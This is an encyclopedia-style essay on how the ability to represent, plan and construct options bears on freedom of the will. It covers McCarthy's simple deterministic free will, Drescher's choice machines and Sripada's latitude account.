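# How the ability to represent and plan among options bears on agency and freedom

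## Options, choice and degrees of freedom

In the philosophy of action, an option is a course of action open to an agent, and to choose is to settle on one option rather than another. A rat makes a choice in this sense when it reaches a fork in a maze it has run before, expects food on the right and none on the left, and goes right. A college student deciding how to spend her spring holiday also makes a choice, but a more complex one. She could join her friends at the beach, visit her family, stay in her dormitory and catch up on biochemistry, paint all week, or take extra shifts in the cafeteria to cover her next tuition bill. As she considers these options, she begins to doubt whether she wants the medical career that the biochemistry is for, and this makes her think of further options. Both examples come from the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who holds that the power to construct options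 is what makes humans freer than other animals. Several other philosophers and some computer scientists have also linked freedom to the range of actions an agent can represent, plan and choose among.

### Agents and option sets

*Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract on where an agent's options come from, uses *agent* broadly to mean anything capable of intentional action or, at the least, of selecting from within itself among competing courses of behaviour. The weaker condition allows rats to count as agents even if it is unsettled whether they form intentions.

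Deciding has two parts, construction and selection. In construction, the agent builds an option set, which consists of the actions or plans it represents and the outcomes it expects from them. In selection, it weighs these options and picks one. The rat's option set has two members, while the student's has at least five and grows as she deliberates. In *Free Will as a Psychological Accomplishment*, Nahmias divides the process into more steps: recognising that the situation calls for a decision, imagining options, evaluating them, deciding, forming an intention, and using willpower to keep to it when tempted. He adds a capacity for habit and self-binding, which lets people act on earlier decisions without deliberating again. He thinks philosophers have written a lot about evaluation and decision but have neglected imagination, perhaps because it looks passive, since people usually don't control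 which possibilities occur to them. He replies that people sometimes deliberately look for more possibilities, and that a choice can be free without every part of it being under voluntary control.

An option can be a single movement, such as a turn to the right, or a plan, which is a series of actions ordered over time so that together they bring about some result. Planning quickly enlarges the set of options. A student with three tasks to do over three days, one a day, has six possible schedules. It is much less clear whether these count as six options in any sense that matters for freedom.

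### Available options and represented options

An available option is one an agent could carry out, whether or not the agent has thought of it. A represented option is one the agent has in mind. *Options as mentalia* illustrates the difference with someone deciding where to take a partner for dinner. Every restaurant in town may be available to her, but she chooses only among those she knows about.

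An agent can also represent an option that is not available. *Options Must Be External* (Koon 2020) discusses a case adapted from the philosopher Brian Hedden. Jane stands before a raging creek that she can wade across. Her double, Twin Jane, is in exactly the same mental state but stands before a creek that she cannot cross. If Jane has crossing in mind, Twin Jane does too, although that option is not available to her.

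Philosophers disagree about which of these to call an "option". According to *Options as mentalia*, all options are mental representations of courses of behaviour that the agent considers feasible for itself. On this view, a painter deciding what to paint is choosing among her own ideas of what she could paint, rather than among things that already exist in the world. The account also explains why option sets are finite, since a mind can represent only some of the endless actions that are possible in the world. Hedden takes a similar view, requiring that agents in the same mental state always have the same options, but he also requires that an agent be able to carry out each of her options.

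Koon argues that these two requirements cannot both be true. Any agent at any moment could have a mental duplicate who is struck by lightning and dies in the next instant. The duplicate cannot do anything, so by the ability requirement she has no options. But if options depend on mental state alone, the original agent has none either, and nobody short of a god would ever have an option. Koon keeps the ability requirement and concludes that options depend partly on the outside world.

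The argument looks sound against Hedden's combination, but it is a weaker objection to the idea of a represented option. Koon is concerned with what an agent rationally ought to do, and it makes little sense to tell someone that she ought to do what she cannot. *Options as mentalia* describes what an agent chooses among, and she does not choose among restaurants she has never heard of. Both notions are worth keeping if they are kept separate, because a claim about freedom may be true of one and false of the other. Closing a mountain path that nobody knew about removes an available option but changes no one's option set. Social disadvantage can shrink a person's option set without removing any available option. As *Options as mentalia* points out, a person may lack the information to imagine becoming a doctor, or may imagine it but dismiss it as not feasible for someone like her. In either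 case, medicine is missing from her option set, even if a medical school would have admitted her.

### Freedom of the will and freedom of action

Freedom of action concerns what the world and other people permit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) quotes Thomas Hobbes, who defined liberty as "the absence of all the impediments to action" that are not part of the agent's own nature. Freedom of the will is the agent's power to control its own choices. A prisoner can keep that power while a locked door takes away most of her freedom of action. The encyclopedia's example of Luke, an agoraphobic man, is the opposite case. Nobody has locked Luke in, and he would go outside if he chose to. But he cannot make that choice, because he has an irresistible desire to avoid even choosing to go outside.

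Nahmias similarly distinguishes having free will, which means having the psychological capacities to make and carry out decisions, from choosing freely, which means having had a reasonable opportunity to use them. Metanexus' *Free Will* describes the liberties to buy what one wants, travel and choose one's reading as "surface freedoms", which a person could enjoy in full while other people secretly manipulated her choices.

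Political philosophers and economists mostly study freedom of action. They distinguish specific freedom, the freedom to do a particular thing, from overall freedom, how free a person is on the whole. *Freedom and its Distribution* (Schmidt 2013) develops a theory of both. One influential approach, which the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu took in 1990, ties overall freedom to the number of alternatives a person has.

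Writers have come to use similar language about the will, because an agent with only one course open to it has no choice to make, and each further alternative seems to give it more to choose from. Political writers count the alternatives that laws, money and other people leave open, while in discussions of the will, writers count those an agent can bring to mind because, as Nahmias observes, people typically cannot choose an option they have not considered. An agent can therefore choose and carry out roughly those alternatives that fall in both groups, and losing alternatives from either group can leave it with fewer.

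### Determinism and the control condition

Most of the philosophical debate about free will has concerned determinism, the thesis that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. Peter van Inwagen's shorter version, which Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) quote, is that there is "at any instant exactly one physically possible future". If determinism is true, the rat was always going to turn right, and the student was always going to end up with the plan she does.

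Incompatibilists hold that determinism would rule out free will. The best-known argument for this is van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor those events are up to us, so our acts would not be up to us either.

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if every event is determined by earlier ones. Sekatskaya and Schurz distinguish two ways of defending it. One is to deny that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise. Compatibilists who take this approach can appeal to a kind of case Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969, in which a hidden observer would step in if an agent were about to depart from a certain course. The agent takes that course for her own reasons, so the observer does nothing. She seems responsible for what she did, although she could not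 have done anything else. She may have represented several options when only one was available.

The more traditional defence keeps the ability to do otherwise but reads it as a conditional, meaning that the agent would have done otherwise if she had chosen to. This can be true in a deterministic world. Even if the past and the laws of nature fixed that John kept his hand down, it can still be true that he would have raised it had he chosen to. Luke's case shows that this reading is too generous, since he would have done otherwise had he chosen to, yet he cannot make that choice. Incompatibilists respond by asking whether the agent could have chosen differently with everything up to the moment of choice held fixed. If determinism is true, nobody could have.

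Many compatibilists instead require some form of control. The control condition, as used here, requires that an agent's action depend on its evaluations, so that it would have acted otherwise had it evaluated otherwise. This handles Luke better than the simple conditional does, because he might judge that going out would be best and still be unable to choose it. A person acting under a compulsion fails the condition in the same way. The rat meets it, because if the food were moved to the left and the rat learned of the change, it would turn left. If the student is freer than the rat, this condition alone cannot explain why.

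We can compare option sets without settling whether determinism is true. A deterministic world may have only one possible future, but an agent in it can still represent five possible futures. Nahmias notes that most incompatibilists also think free will requires the capacities for reflective and rational decision-making, and that these capacities are compatible with determinism. They disagree with compatibilists about whether free will requires anything more.

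### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

On some views, freedom is all or nothing. If a free choice is one that could have gone differently given exactly the same past, then each choice either meets that standard or doesn't, and there is no obvious sense in which one agent meets it more than another.

Others think freedom comes in degrees. D. J. O'Connor wrote in 1972 that it is "not an all-or-nothing property but a matter of degree", and Watkins made the same point independently in a 1975 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Spinoza, who denied free will altogether, allowed for a kind of self-determination that comes in degrees. Nahmias holds that free will consists of capacities to imagine, evaluate and carry out decisions. It comes in degrees because people have these capacities to different extents and get better or worse chances to use them.

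The psychologist Silvan Tomkins, in a passage reproduced by the Tomkins Institute, separated the question of how free a system is from the question of whether it is determined. Two computers may be equally determined, he wrote, and yet one may be more complex, able to do more, and in that sense freer. He said much the same of a plant, an amoeba and a man. By complexity he meant the number of independently variable states of a system. This differs from the number of options a system represents, because a system such as a thunderstorm can have a great many such states without representing any of them.

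Timothy O'Connor (not D. J. O'Connor), an incompatibilist, combines the two approaches in *Degrees of Freedom* (2009). He holds that freedom of choice requires a capacity that an agent either has or lacks, and that when an agent has it, particular choices can be more or less free along several dimensions. In a 2000 book quoted by Nahmias, O'Connor described free agents as "capable of representing diverse, sophisticated plans of action", so the range of plans an agent can represent is at least a natural candidate for one of these dimensions.

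The combined view matters for any attempt to rank agents by their options. If freedom comes in degrees with no threshold, the rat has a little freedom, and each new option might add more. If there is a threshold, an agent below it has no freedom, however many options it represents, so counting options can only compare the freedom of agents above it.

### The claim and the questions it raises

The claim at issue is that, other things being equal, an agent is freer when it represents more options as it decides. This goes beyond the familiar idea that a free agent needs at least one alternative. It also differs from the political claim that people are freer when more courses of action are available to them.

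It is not obvious what having "more" options should mean. If a medical student can catch a bus to the studio at five past nine as well as one at nine, few people would think the second bus makes her noticeably freer. Yet a simple count gives that bus the same weight as the option of giving up medicine for painting. The choice of measure also affects how agents rank. Rats, apes and people differ in how many actions they can represent, how far ahead they can plan and how different their alternatives are from one another, and these measures may not all put them in the same order.

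It is also unclear whether machines belong on the scale. Route-planning software can compare thousands of routes and recommend one based on how it scores them. If only representing and comparing options mattered, the software would rank above the student. One could accept that result, or take it as a sign that the count leaves something out, such as a threshold capacity like O'Connor's or a requirement that the options matter to the agent.

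## Choice as comparing the consequences of alternatives

In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, John McCarthy (2005), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described what he regarded as the most basic form of free will. A system works out what would follow from each of several actions, then does the one whose consequences it prefers. The system could be a person, an animal or a program, and everything it does could follow from earlier causes. Software that scores thousands of routes and picks the best comes close to this description.

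The idea is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle held that mature humans choose after deliberating about the means available to them. McCarthy placed himself in the tradition of Locke and Hume. In a passage that opens Repetti's *The Counterfactual Theory of Free Will* (2010), Locke described liberty as the power to hold back from acting on a desire while weighing its object against others. McCarthy's contribution was to put the idea into formal logic, so that a programmer could build a system that fitted it.

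### The formulas and greedy John

McCarthy used situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about the effects of actions. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at one instant. Result(a, s) is the situation that would follow if action a took place in situation s. Facts about Result cover many possible actions without specifying which one takes place, so the future branches. A second expression, Occurs(a, s), means that action a takes place in s. Adding enough Occurs statements to cover every situation leaves only one possible future, which makes the theory deterministic.

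Simple deterministic free will needs both expressions. A first process uses Result to work out where each action would lead, and a second picks an action. For an actor with two actions, a1 and a2, McCarthy's formulas are:

```
Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
    if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s))
    then a1 else a2
```

In the first formula, the actor does whatever Choose returns. In the second, Choose returns a1 if the actor prefers the outcome of a1, and a2 otherwise.

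McCarthy's example is a man he calls greedy John, who has two actions in situation S0:

```
Result(A1, S0) = S1      Wealth(John, S1) = $2,000,000
Result(A2, S0) = S2      Wealth(John, S2) = $1,000,000
```

John prefers any situation in which he has more money to any in which he has less, so he prefers S1 to S2. Choose therefore returns A1, and the first formula gives Occurs(Does(John, A1), S0), which means that John takes the $2 million. Nothing random happens, and anyone who knew these facts about John could have predicted his choice. He also meets the control condition, because if he had preferred to be poorer, the same two formulas would have led him to A2.

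McCarthy stressed that the situations an agent compares are approximations that leave out most of the world. They can also be wrong. Twin Jane cannot cross the creek in front of her, but she can compare crossing it with staying put, just as Jane does. The account is therefore about the options an agent represents, whether or not they are available.

### Why a deterministic system needs several futures

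A system with only one possible future still has to use a theory that contains several. John was always going to take A1, but he takes it because it came out better than A2 in a comparison, and the comparison needs a value for A2. A theory that contained only the actual future would be no use to him, since he would have to know his choice before he could write the theory down.

McCarthy and Hayes gave the example of a Mr Smith who is offered $250 for his car and is not going to sell at that price. He still has to consider the situation in which he sells. He can fill in very few details of that situation, but enough to turn the offer down.

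They had met the problem as programmers who wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving that some course of action would achieve its goal. Such a program has to treat several actions as possible "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". Their solution was a definition of *can* that treats the world as a set of connected machines that send signals to one another, where each machine's present state and the signals it receives determine its next state. To find out what one machine can do, they imagined cutting its outgoing wires and sending other signals down them. The machine can bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those wires would bring it about, regardless of which signals the machine will actually send.

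In a worked example, three machines start at 0, and machine 2 keeps a running total of the signals it receives. Machine 1 first sends a 2, which raises the total from 0 to 2. The total never falls, so it will never be 1. Machine 1 can still make the total 1, because the total would have been 1 if machine 1 had first sent a 1 instead of a 2. Machine 3 cannot, because machine 1's signal takes the total past 1 whatever machine 3 sends. McCarthy (2000) returned to the example in a paper on free will and took as his motto "I can, but I won't", which he credited to four-year-old Sarah McCarthy.

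On this definition, what a person can do depends on where one draws the boundary between the person and everything else. If the boundary is at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If it is at the nerves that lead to his muscles, he cannot jump over the building, but he can ride a unicycle, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright. If it is between his will and the part of the brain that stores what he knows, he cannot dial the President's private number, because he does not know it. McCarthy and Hayes thought that people use all of these notions of "can" and saw no need to look for a single best one.

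In the 2000 paper, McCarthy distinguished an external aspect of free will, which is the set of results an agent can achieve, from an introspective aspect, which is the agent's knowledge of that set. These correspond roughly to available and represented options. Simple deterministic free will requires an agent to represent its options only to a modest degree. The agent has to work out the consequences of at least two actions, but it does not have to know that it is making a choice.

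### "Could" as reachability

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used the same kind of program to explain what people mean when they say they could do something. A simple planning program has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions that turn one state into another. It collects the states it can reach from the start. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it can add Berkeley to the collection before anyone makes the trip. Once the goal is in the collection, the program has a plan. The program has to treat its own basic actions as reachable from the outset, or it would have nothing to build plans from.

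Yudkowsky proposes that "could" expresses reachability in this sense. "I could get to Berkeley" means the speaker has found a series of actions that would take her there if she carried them out. He thinks the human brain has a planner of this sort, and that people mistake its labels for features of the world. The claim that only one future is physically possible then seems to contradict the many possibilities they perceive. But a man with no wish to die can truly say that he could step off a cliff, because stepping is one of his basic actions, even if it is physically impossible that he will choose to. McCarthy had noticed the same two uses of the word, writing in 2000 that in one sense he could climb onto his roof and jump off, and in another he couldn't.

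### Choice machines

The computer scientist Gary Drescher calls systems that choose in this way *choice machines*, and McCarthy thought Drescher's account was close to his own. Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) describes an agent in a virtual world run by a deterministic program, with fruit on one side of the agent and a cliff on the other. The agent works out that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would make it fall, so it moves right. It never moves left, because it has worked out what moving left would lead to. An agent that refused to deliberate on the grounds that everything was already settled would do worse.

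Drescher argues in *Good and Real* (2006) that an agent like this makes a choice even if the outcome was predetermined, because choosing is a mechanical process that takes place either way. To people who object that the agent makes no choice, he replies that one might as well say a motor exerts no force because its turning was predetermined. Clark quotes this passage in his review of the book, also titled *Good and Real*.

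In the 2009 talk, Drescher also gives what amounts to a reply to the Consequence Argument, which relies on the premise that the remote past is not up to us. Suppose the universe is deterministic. Under the laws of physics, its total state a billion years ago either leads to Drescher's right hand being up now or doesn't. He cannot change that state or cause it to have been different. Still, if he raised his hand, the state would have been one that led to a raised hand, and if he kept his hand down, it would not. Drescher concludes that he has exactly as much choice about whether the past state was one that led to a raised hand as he has about whether to raise it. An incompatibilist could agree that he has as much choice about one as about the other, and conclude that he has no choice about either.

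All of this depends on what *would* be true if an agent did something, and Drescher said in the talk that he had no formal theory of that relation. Determinism makes such a theory harder to give. The agent by the cliff is going to move right, so asking what would happen if it moved left means supposing something that its own program rules out. Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a decision theory for agents embedded in their environments needs a way to reason from such logically impossible suppositions. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that even the defenders of one such theory admit that they lack a satisfactory account of how to do this.

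McCarthy's formulas take Result as given, so they have the same gap. The gap makes no difference to greedy John's choice, but it does in Newcomb's Problem, where a highly reliable predictor offers someone a visible $1,000 and a closed box. The box contains $1 million if the predictor foresaw that she would take only the box, and nothing otherwise. If she considers only what her action can cause, she will take both, since the contents of the box are already fixed. Drescher recommends taking only the box, because if she did that, the million would be there. Two people who want money equally could therefore choose differently because they disagree about what would follow from each action.

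### Whether a represented alternative is a real one

An incompatibilist can accept all this as a description of how deciding works and still deny that it amounts to freedom. The situation in which John ends up with $1 million exists only in his calculations. Given the past and the laws of nature, he could not have taken A2. It may have seemed open to him only because he had not finished calculating, but not knowing what he would do did not give him the power to do something else.

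Drescher's comparison with a motor does not answer this objection. It shows that a predetermined choice is still a choice, but nobody thinks a motor is free because it really exerts force. McCarthy and Hayes's definition of *can* goes further, because it does not depend on anyone's ignorance. It is a fact about the three machines that the total would have been 1 if machine 1 had sent a 1. But this ability to do otherwise is still conditional, which is not enough for the incompatibilist. McCarthy did not claim to provide more, and he was content for readers whose philosophy required it to call his subject "imitation free will".

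The account shows that a deterministic agent makes no mistake when it treats several actions as open while it deliberates. It must treat them as open to decide by comparing them, and its conclusions about each may be true.

Luke, the agoraphobic man, is a problem even for compatibilists who are satisfied with that. A planner would count the street as reachable for him, so Yudkowsky's reading of "could" implies that he could go outside, just as the simple conditional does. McCarthy's formulas don't clearly exclude him either, because McCarthy left a theory of Prefers for later. If Luke's overpowering desire to stay in counts as his preference, then he compares two outcomes, picks the one he prefers and has simple deterministic free will. To exclude him, as the control condition does, Prefers would have to stand for his own evaluation of the outcomes rather than his strongest desire.

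### Why the lookup table fails

McCarthy's criterion is about how a system works inside, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system meets it. He gives the example of two programs that play tic-tac-toe. The first, like the usual program, considers its available moves and where each would lead. The second looks up the current position in a table that lists a move for every position, which is feasible because the game has so few. The two programs would play identically, but only the first has simple deterministic free will, because the second never compares moves.

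This distinction makes a practical difference. If someone reverses the first program's preferences so that it tries to lose, it will immediately start choosing losing moves, using the same search. The second program has no preferences to reverse, so somebody would have to make a new table. The first program's moves depend on its own evaluations, while the table preserves the results of evaluations that someone or something else made earlier.

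The computer scientist Ken Thompson had built table-based programs for chess endings with five or fewer pieces. A table for the whole game was not feasible, so the full chess programs of the time all looked ahead, and McCarthy conjectured that any successful one would have to. He concluded that chess programs had free will in his sense and that almost all other programs lacked it.

McCarthy thought that almost no animals could compare the consequences of alternatives. He supposed that when a frog sees a fly and flicks out its tongue, it reacts directly to what it sees and does not compare catching the fly with leaving it alone. He admitted that this was a prejudice and described a finding that would change his mind. Part of a frog's brain might respond differently to the taste of different flies, and respond in the same way, only more weakly, when the frog merely sees one. If a frog looking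 at two flies went through both responses in turn and then chose consistently between the flies according to taste, McCarthy would grant that it was comparing consequences. He was less sure about apes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had told him of experiments suggesting that apes sometimes compare consequences, and McCarthy proposed his own experiment to find out.

The verdict on chess programs rests on better evidence than the verdict on frogs. A programmer can read a chess program's code to check that it compares moves. McCarthy had no comparable evidence about frogs, and his view of animals was mostly a guess about what researchers would find.

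The criterion also excludes much of what people do. McCarthy pointed out that practice often replaces comparison with an automatic response, and that this is often the purpose of practising. A driver who has learned to brake without thinking is not exercising simple deterministic free will at that moment, any more than someone who blinks. McCarthy's formulas cover only the current decision, whereas Nahmias's account makes room for habit.

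### Whether this makes free will too cheap

Greedy John, who has two actions and one desire, meets this definition of free will, and so does an ordinary tic-tac-toe program. Route-planning software is a less clear case because it compares the driver's options, while its own action is only to recommend one. A self-driving car that used the same search to steer itself would meet the definition. Many people will think the definition is too easy to satisfy to be one of free will. The philosopher Christian List, for example, denies that chess computers have free will. Dennett held that a system has to be complex to have it, and the philosopher Patrick Suppes also linked free action to complexity. McCarthy disagreed with both and thought it would be interesting to design the simplest possible system with free will.

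McCarthy defended his approach partly on grounds of method. Researchers in artificial intelligence start with the simplest cases because they can build only what they understand, and he recommended that philosophers do the same. He deliberately left out the awareness of having free will and the practice of praising and blaming. His verdict on chess programs is therefore less startling than it sounds, since it doesn't imply that a program can be blamed for its moves. In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, Dennett conceded that nobody had yet devised a problem-free compatibilism that also delivered responsibility in the traditional sense. McCarthy largely avoided this difficulty by not trying to account for responsibility. He did observe that his criterion is close to an old legal test of insanity, which asks whether a defendant could understand the nature and consequences of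 his acts. If so, the ability to compare consequences may be necessary for responsibility but not sufficient.

McCarthy also said in his 2000 paper that free will comes in degrees, and that a car has none, a chess program has a little and a human being has a lot. The chess program scores each move and picks the one with the highest score. A human player compares the consequences of different moves in detail and also thinks about her moves as a set, for instance when she notices that a position is cramped because it leaves her few moves that aren't disastrous. McCarthy guessed that a program would need to do more of this kind of thinking to play as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a millionth of the computation.

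This counts against measuring freedom by the number of options. A program like Deep Blue examines vastly more moves than any human player, but McCarthy still put the human far above it because of how each handles its options. The 2005 paper includes a rough way to call one situation "at least as free" as another, but its basic definition doesn't depend on the number of options, so a system that compares two alternatives satisfies it as fully as one that compares two hundred.

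The definition also doesn't specify where the alternatives come from, because Choose starts with a1 and a2 already in place. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz, 2020) argues that it is difficult even to describe an agent's options correctly. An option should not include anything the agent is unsure of, yet her options should be detailed enough to distinguish every act available to her, and these two demands often conflict. If Jane is unsure whether she can get across the creek, for instance, "wade across" includes too much. The rules of chess supply a complete list of legal moves, but the student planning her spring holiday had to come up with her options herself.

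## Freedom as the power to construct options

The student had to think of spending the whole week in the studio before she could weigh it against catching up on biochemistry. Chandra Sripada argues that this step is important in a 2016 essay, which begins by separating two questions. The existence question is whether free will is possible at all, in a deterministic world or any other. The comparative question is which psychological features explain why humans are free and simple animals are not. Sripada assumes that unimpaired adults have free will and tries to answer the comparative question.

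### Why the control condition is not enough

Sripada thinks that many compatibilists have a plausible answer to the existence question but have said very little about the comparative one. Some define freedom as the ability to do otherwise and others as control, but both rely on some version of the control condition. That condition concerns how an agent selects among her options, so she can meet it however few options she has and wherever they came from.

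According to Sripada, birds, rabbits and honeybees also meet the control condition. An animal feeding in one patch can represent staying there and moving on to the next, and it weighs these options according to its needs and what it expects to gain or lose from each. If it weighed them differently, it would act differently. By the control condition alone, a rabbit that moves its leg is as free as a man who moves his hand. Sripada still regards the condition as necessary for freedom but concludes that something else must explain the difference between the man and the rabbit.

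McCarthy would have disputed the claim about honeybees, since he doubted that most animals compare anything. But one simple animal that does is enough for the argument, and there is good evidence that rats do. *Hippocampal representations of alternative possibilities are flexibly generated to meet cognitive demands* (2026) reports recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, while rats foraged among patches whose chances of reward kept changing. The rats' brains represented alternative paths in proportion to their relative value, and these representations predicted the rats' next decisions. The rats' brains also represented distant patches, so a rat may have more in mind than the two turns in Sripada's example.

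Sripada suggests that philosophers overlooked the power to construct options because they were mostly answering sceptics who worried about determinism. These philosophers concentrated on capacities that seem to conflict with determinism, such as the ability to do otherwise. They rarely discussed imagination, because determinism does not seem to prevent people from imagining things.

However, some compatibilists require more than the control condition. Nahmias quotes Harry Frankfurt, who requires a capacity for "reflective self-evaluation", and Jay Wallace, who requires the power to grasp and apply moral reasons. Rabbits presumably have neither, so these philosophers can answer the comparative question in terms of selection. Sripada replies that an agent who gets better at selecting becomes more rational, not freer. He supports this by comparing two imaginary creatures, one that chooses well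 from a few options and one that chooses less well from a great many. But the line between freedom and rationality is not obvious. Nahmias, who agrees with Sripada that imagination is important, also counts evaluation and willpower among the capacities that make up free will.

### Five things that enlarge an option set

Sripada names five attributes that let humans build larger option sets than other animals. He thinks that mollusks and crustaceans clearly lack all five, that primates, cetaceans and some songbirds probably have some of them or their precursors, and that humans have all of them in a highly developed form.

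**Hierarchical planning** is the ability to combine actions into units that each achieve a subgoal, and to combine those units into a plan for a larger goal. The planner can put the units in sequence, reorder them or put one inside another. For example, the student can fit three cafeteria shifts around her painting, and each shift is itself a long series of actions. Sripada mentions a hypothesis that humans use the same kind of hierarchical structure for language, music and action, and that this structure depends heavily on Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe that is more elaborate in humans than in other primates.

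Sripada illustrates the effect with a creature that can perform 10 primitive actions, such as running, pushing, grasping and chewing. If each step of a plan can be any of the 10, there are 10 one-step plans, 100 two-step plans and 1,000 three-step plans. There are 10^20 plans with 20 steps, and a creature that considered one every second would need about three trillion years to consider them all. The total would be higher if a step could also combine several primitive actions, as he allows.

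This number counts all the sequences the creature could put together, most of which would be pointless, such as chewing 20 times with nothing in its mouth. A rat with 10 movements can also string 20 of them together in 10^20 ways, if its body can make any movement after any other, but it presumably can't represent those sequences as plans and compare them. The number therefore measures how many options a planner could draw on, not how many it considers when it decides.

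**A long planning horizon** lets these plans extend further into the future. Sripada cites studies that put animals' planning horizon at a few minutes, and others that put it at up to a day for some animals in some contexts. Humans can think about events decades or even millennia away. According to a leading hypothesis, they do this by recombining elements of episodic memory (memory of what happened, where, when and to whom) into scenes that have not happened yet. This ability adds options whose purpose lies far in the future. A student has little reason to spend a week on biochemistry unless she can represent applying to medical school and, years later, working as a doctor.

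**Metarepresentation** lets an agent treat its own states of mind as things it could change. Sripada compares two agents with the same desires, cravings, habits and principles, only one of whom can represent having them. That agent can consider keeping, strengthening, resisting, regulating or getting rid of each state, so if she has 20 of them, she has 100 options that the other agent lacks. She can also consider acquiring an attitude she has never had. An agent without metarepresentation may want a cigarette and either smoke it or not, but giving up the craving will never occur to him. The student uses metarepresentation when she wonders whether she really wants to be a doctor.

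**Creativity** produces options that no familiar plan contains. Everyone thinks the walls of Troy are impossible to breach until Odysseus finds a way in. Cyrano de Bergerac believes he is too ugly to tell Roxane that he loves her, so he writes her love letters under someone else's name. Sripada describes three processes that psychologists have linked to creativity. Divergent thinking is the ability to produce many answers to an open question, such as what a paper clip could be used for. Analogy is noticing that two domains share a structure, so that an operation that works in one suggests a new operation in the other. Persistence is generating and testing one combination of ideas after another until something works.

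Continuing to look for options does seem to help. *Cognitive and Affective Aspects of Creative Option Generation in Everyday Life Situations* found that people who generated more options for dealing with everyday situations had a more creative best option. This is partly to be expected, because the best of ten ideas will usually be better than the best of three, even if later ideas are no better than earlier ones.

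**Technology** differs from the rest because it is outside the agent's head. Sripada argues that it adds options only indirectly, by adding affordances, the things an environment lets an agent do. People with the right tools and skills can use a pile of wood to make a fire, a hut or a spear, but none of these is an option for someone until she notices it and represents it as something she could do. If the student doesn't know that her phone can order dinner from a hundred restaurants, she has the affordance but not the option. Sripada thinks humans are extremely good at turning affordances into options, so new technology soon enlarges their option sets.

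It follows that two people with equal powers of imagination could differ in freedom because one was born in the Stone Age and the other today. Sripada points out that Neolithic people already had fire, axes and seeds, but they had far fewer affordances to notice than people have now. This result may be welcome, but it makes freedom of the will, which philosophers usually treat as a power of the agent, depend partly on what other people have invented.

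### From option sets to latitude

A large option set could still consist of trivial options. Someone could add "wiggle my little finger one millimetre once", "wiggle it one millimetre twice" and so on to her options without becoming any freer. Sripada therefore measures the size of an option set by the number of distinct ways the agent could express herself, rather than by the number of distinct bodily movements or plans in it.

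To express herself in Sripada's sense, an agent has to act on something she cares about. A care is a lasting, intrinsic commitment, unlike a passing desire. If the student gets up at six and crosses town to see an exhibition because she cares about painting, her action expresses that care. It doesn't have to express all of her cares, or the balance of them. Sripada gives the example of a scientist who cares about knowledge, fame and his career but has also loved ice climbing since he was a boy. When he spends a month climbing in southern Chile, he sets back his career, but the trip still expresses his self. Because acting on one care is enough, a person who cares about many things has many ways to express herself.

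The options also need to differ in what they express. Sripada pictures each care as a dimension along which options can be close together or far apart, and an option set is larger when its options are more spread out.

Sripada calls what an agent gains from such a set *latitude*. The set is a collection of mental representations, and latitude is the opportunity for self-expression that it gives an agent who can act on her evaluations. He distinguishes latitude from control by imagining a person whose option set grows larger or more diverse while her selection process works properly and stays the same. She gains latitude but not control, because her actions already depended on her evaluations. The distinction also helps explain addiction. An addict may imagine a dozen ways to spend the evening, but if he will take the drug however he evaluates them, the other options are not opportunities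 for him.

The word "opportunities" creates a difficulty, though, because a represented option may not be available. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, give the example of someone who plans to see Rembrandt's *Night Watch* tomorrow, not knowing that the museum will be closed. This option doesn't seem to give her an opportunity to express her love of painting. If latitude grew with every option an agent represented, a person could become freer through wishful thinking. The natural solution is to count only represented options that are also available.

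Sripada connects latitude to deep self theories, on which a person is morally responsible for an action if and only if it expresses her self. A woman who gives money to a friend because she cares about him is responsible for doing so, even if she thought of no other option. Sripada separates this responsibility from her freedom, which depends on how many different ways she could have expressed herself and so comes in degrees.

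The account also covers limits on freedom that the control condition misses. A person can respond well to her evaluations and still have little latitude because she finds it hard to imagine the future, which Sripada says appears to be true of people with certain autistic traits. Others may have little because they don't bother to look for options or have never learned how. Ideology can also narrow what people take to be possible, whether or not anyone imposes it by force. Nahmias makes a similar point about women through most of history, whose upbringing gave them little chance to imagine many of the courses of action open to men. He concludes that an external constraint can become an internal one. Latitude also depends on what an agent cares about, so on Sripada's view a yogi who cares only about meditation has very little of it.

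### The argument from experience

Sripada also argues that latitude explains part of what it feels like to be free. Philosophers usually describe this feeling as a sense that one could do something else. Sripada compares two men.

One man has lung cancer and must choose between chemotherapy and radiation. The treatments affect cells differently, but they are about equally likely to save his life and have similarly horrible side effects. The two hospitals offering them are equally good and equally far from his house. The other is a young man from Jean-Paul Sartre's *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, who must choose between going to England to fight with the French Resistance and staying at home with his mother. He wants to fight the Germans because they killed his brother, but his mother would be in despair if he left.

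Both men have two options and both could do otherwise, in the compatibilist's sense. Sripada argues that if the feeling of freedom were only a feeling that one could do otherwise, their experiences of freedom should be the same. He thinks they are quite different. The patient's options feel narrow because there is little distance between them, while Sartre's young man has a dizzying sense of space between his. The student planning her spring holiday has a further experience, which Sripada calls unboundedness, because she is still adding options as she decides. He takes these differences as evidence for the latitude account.

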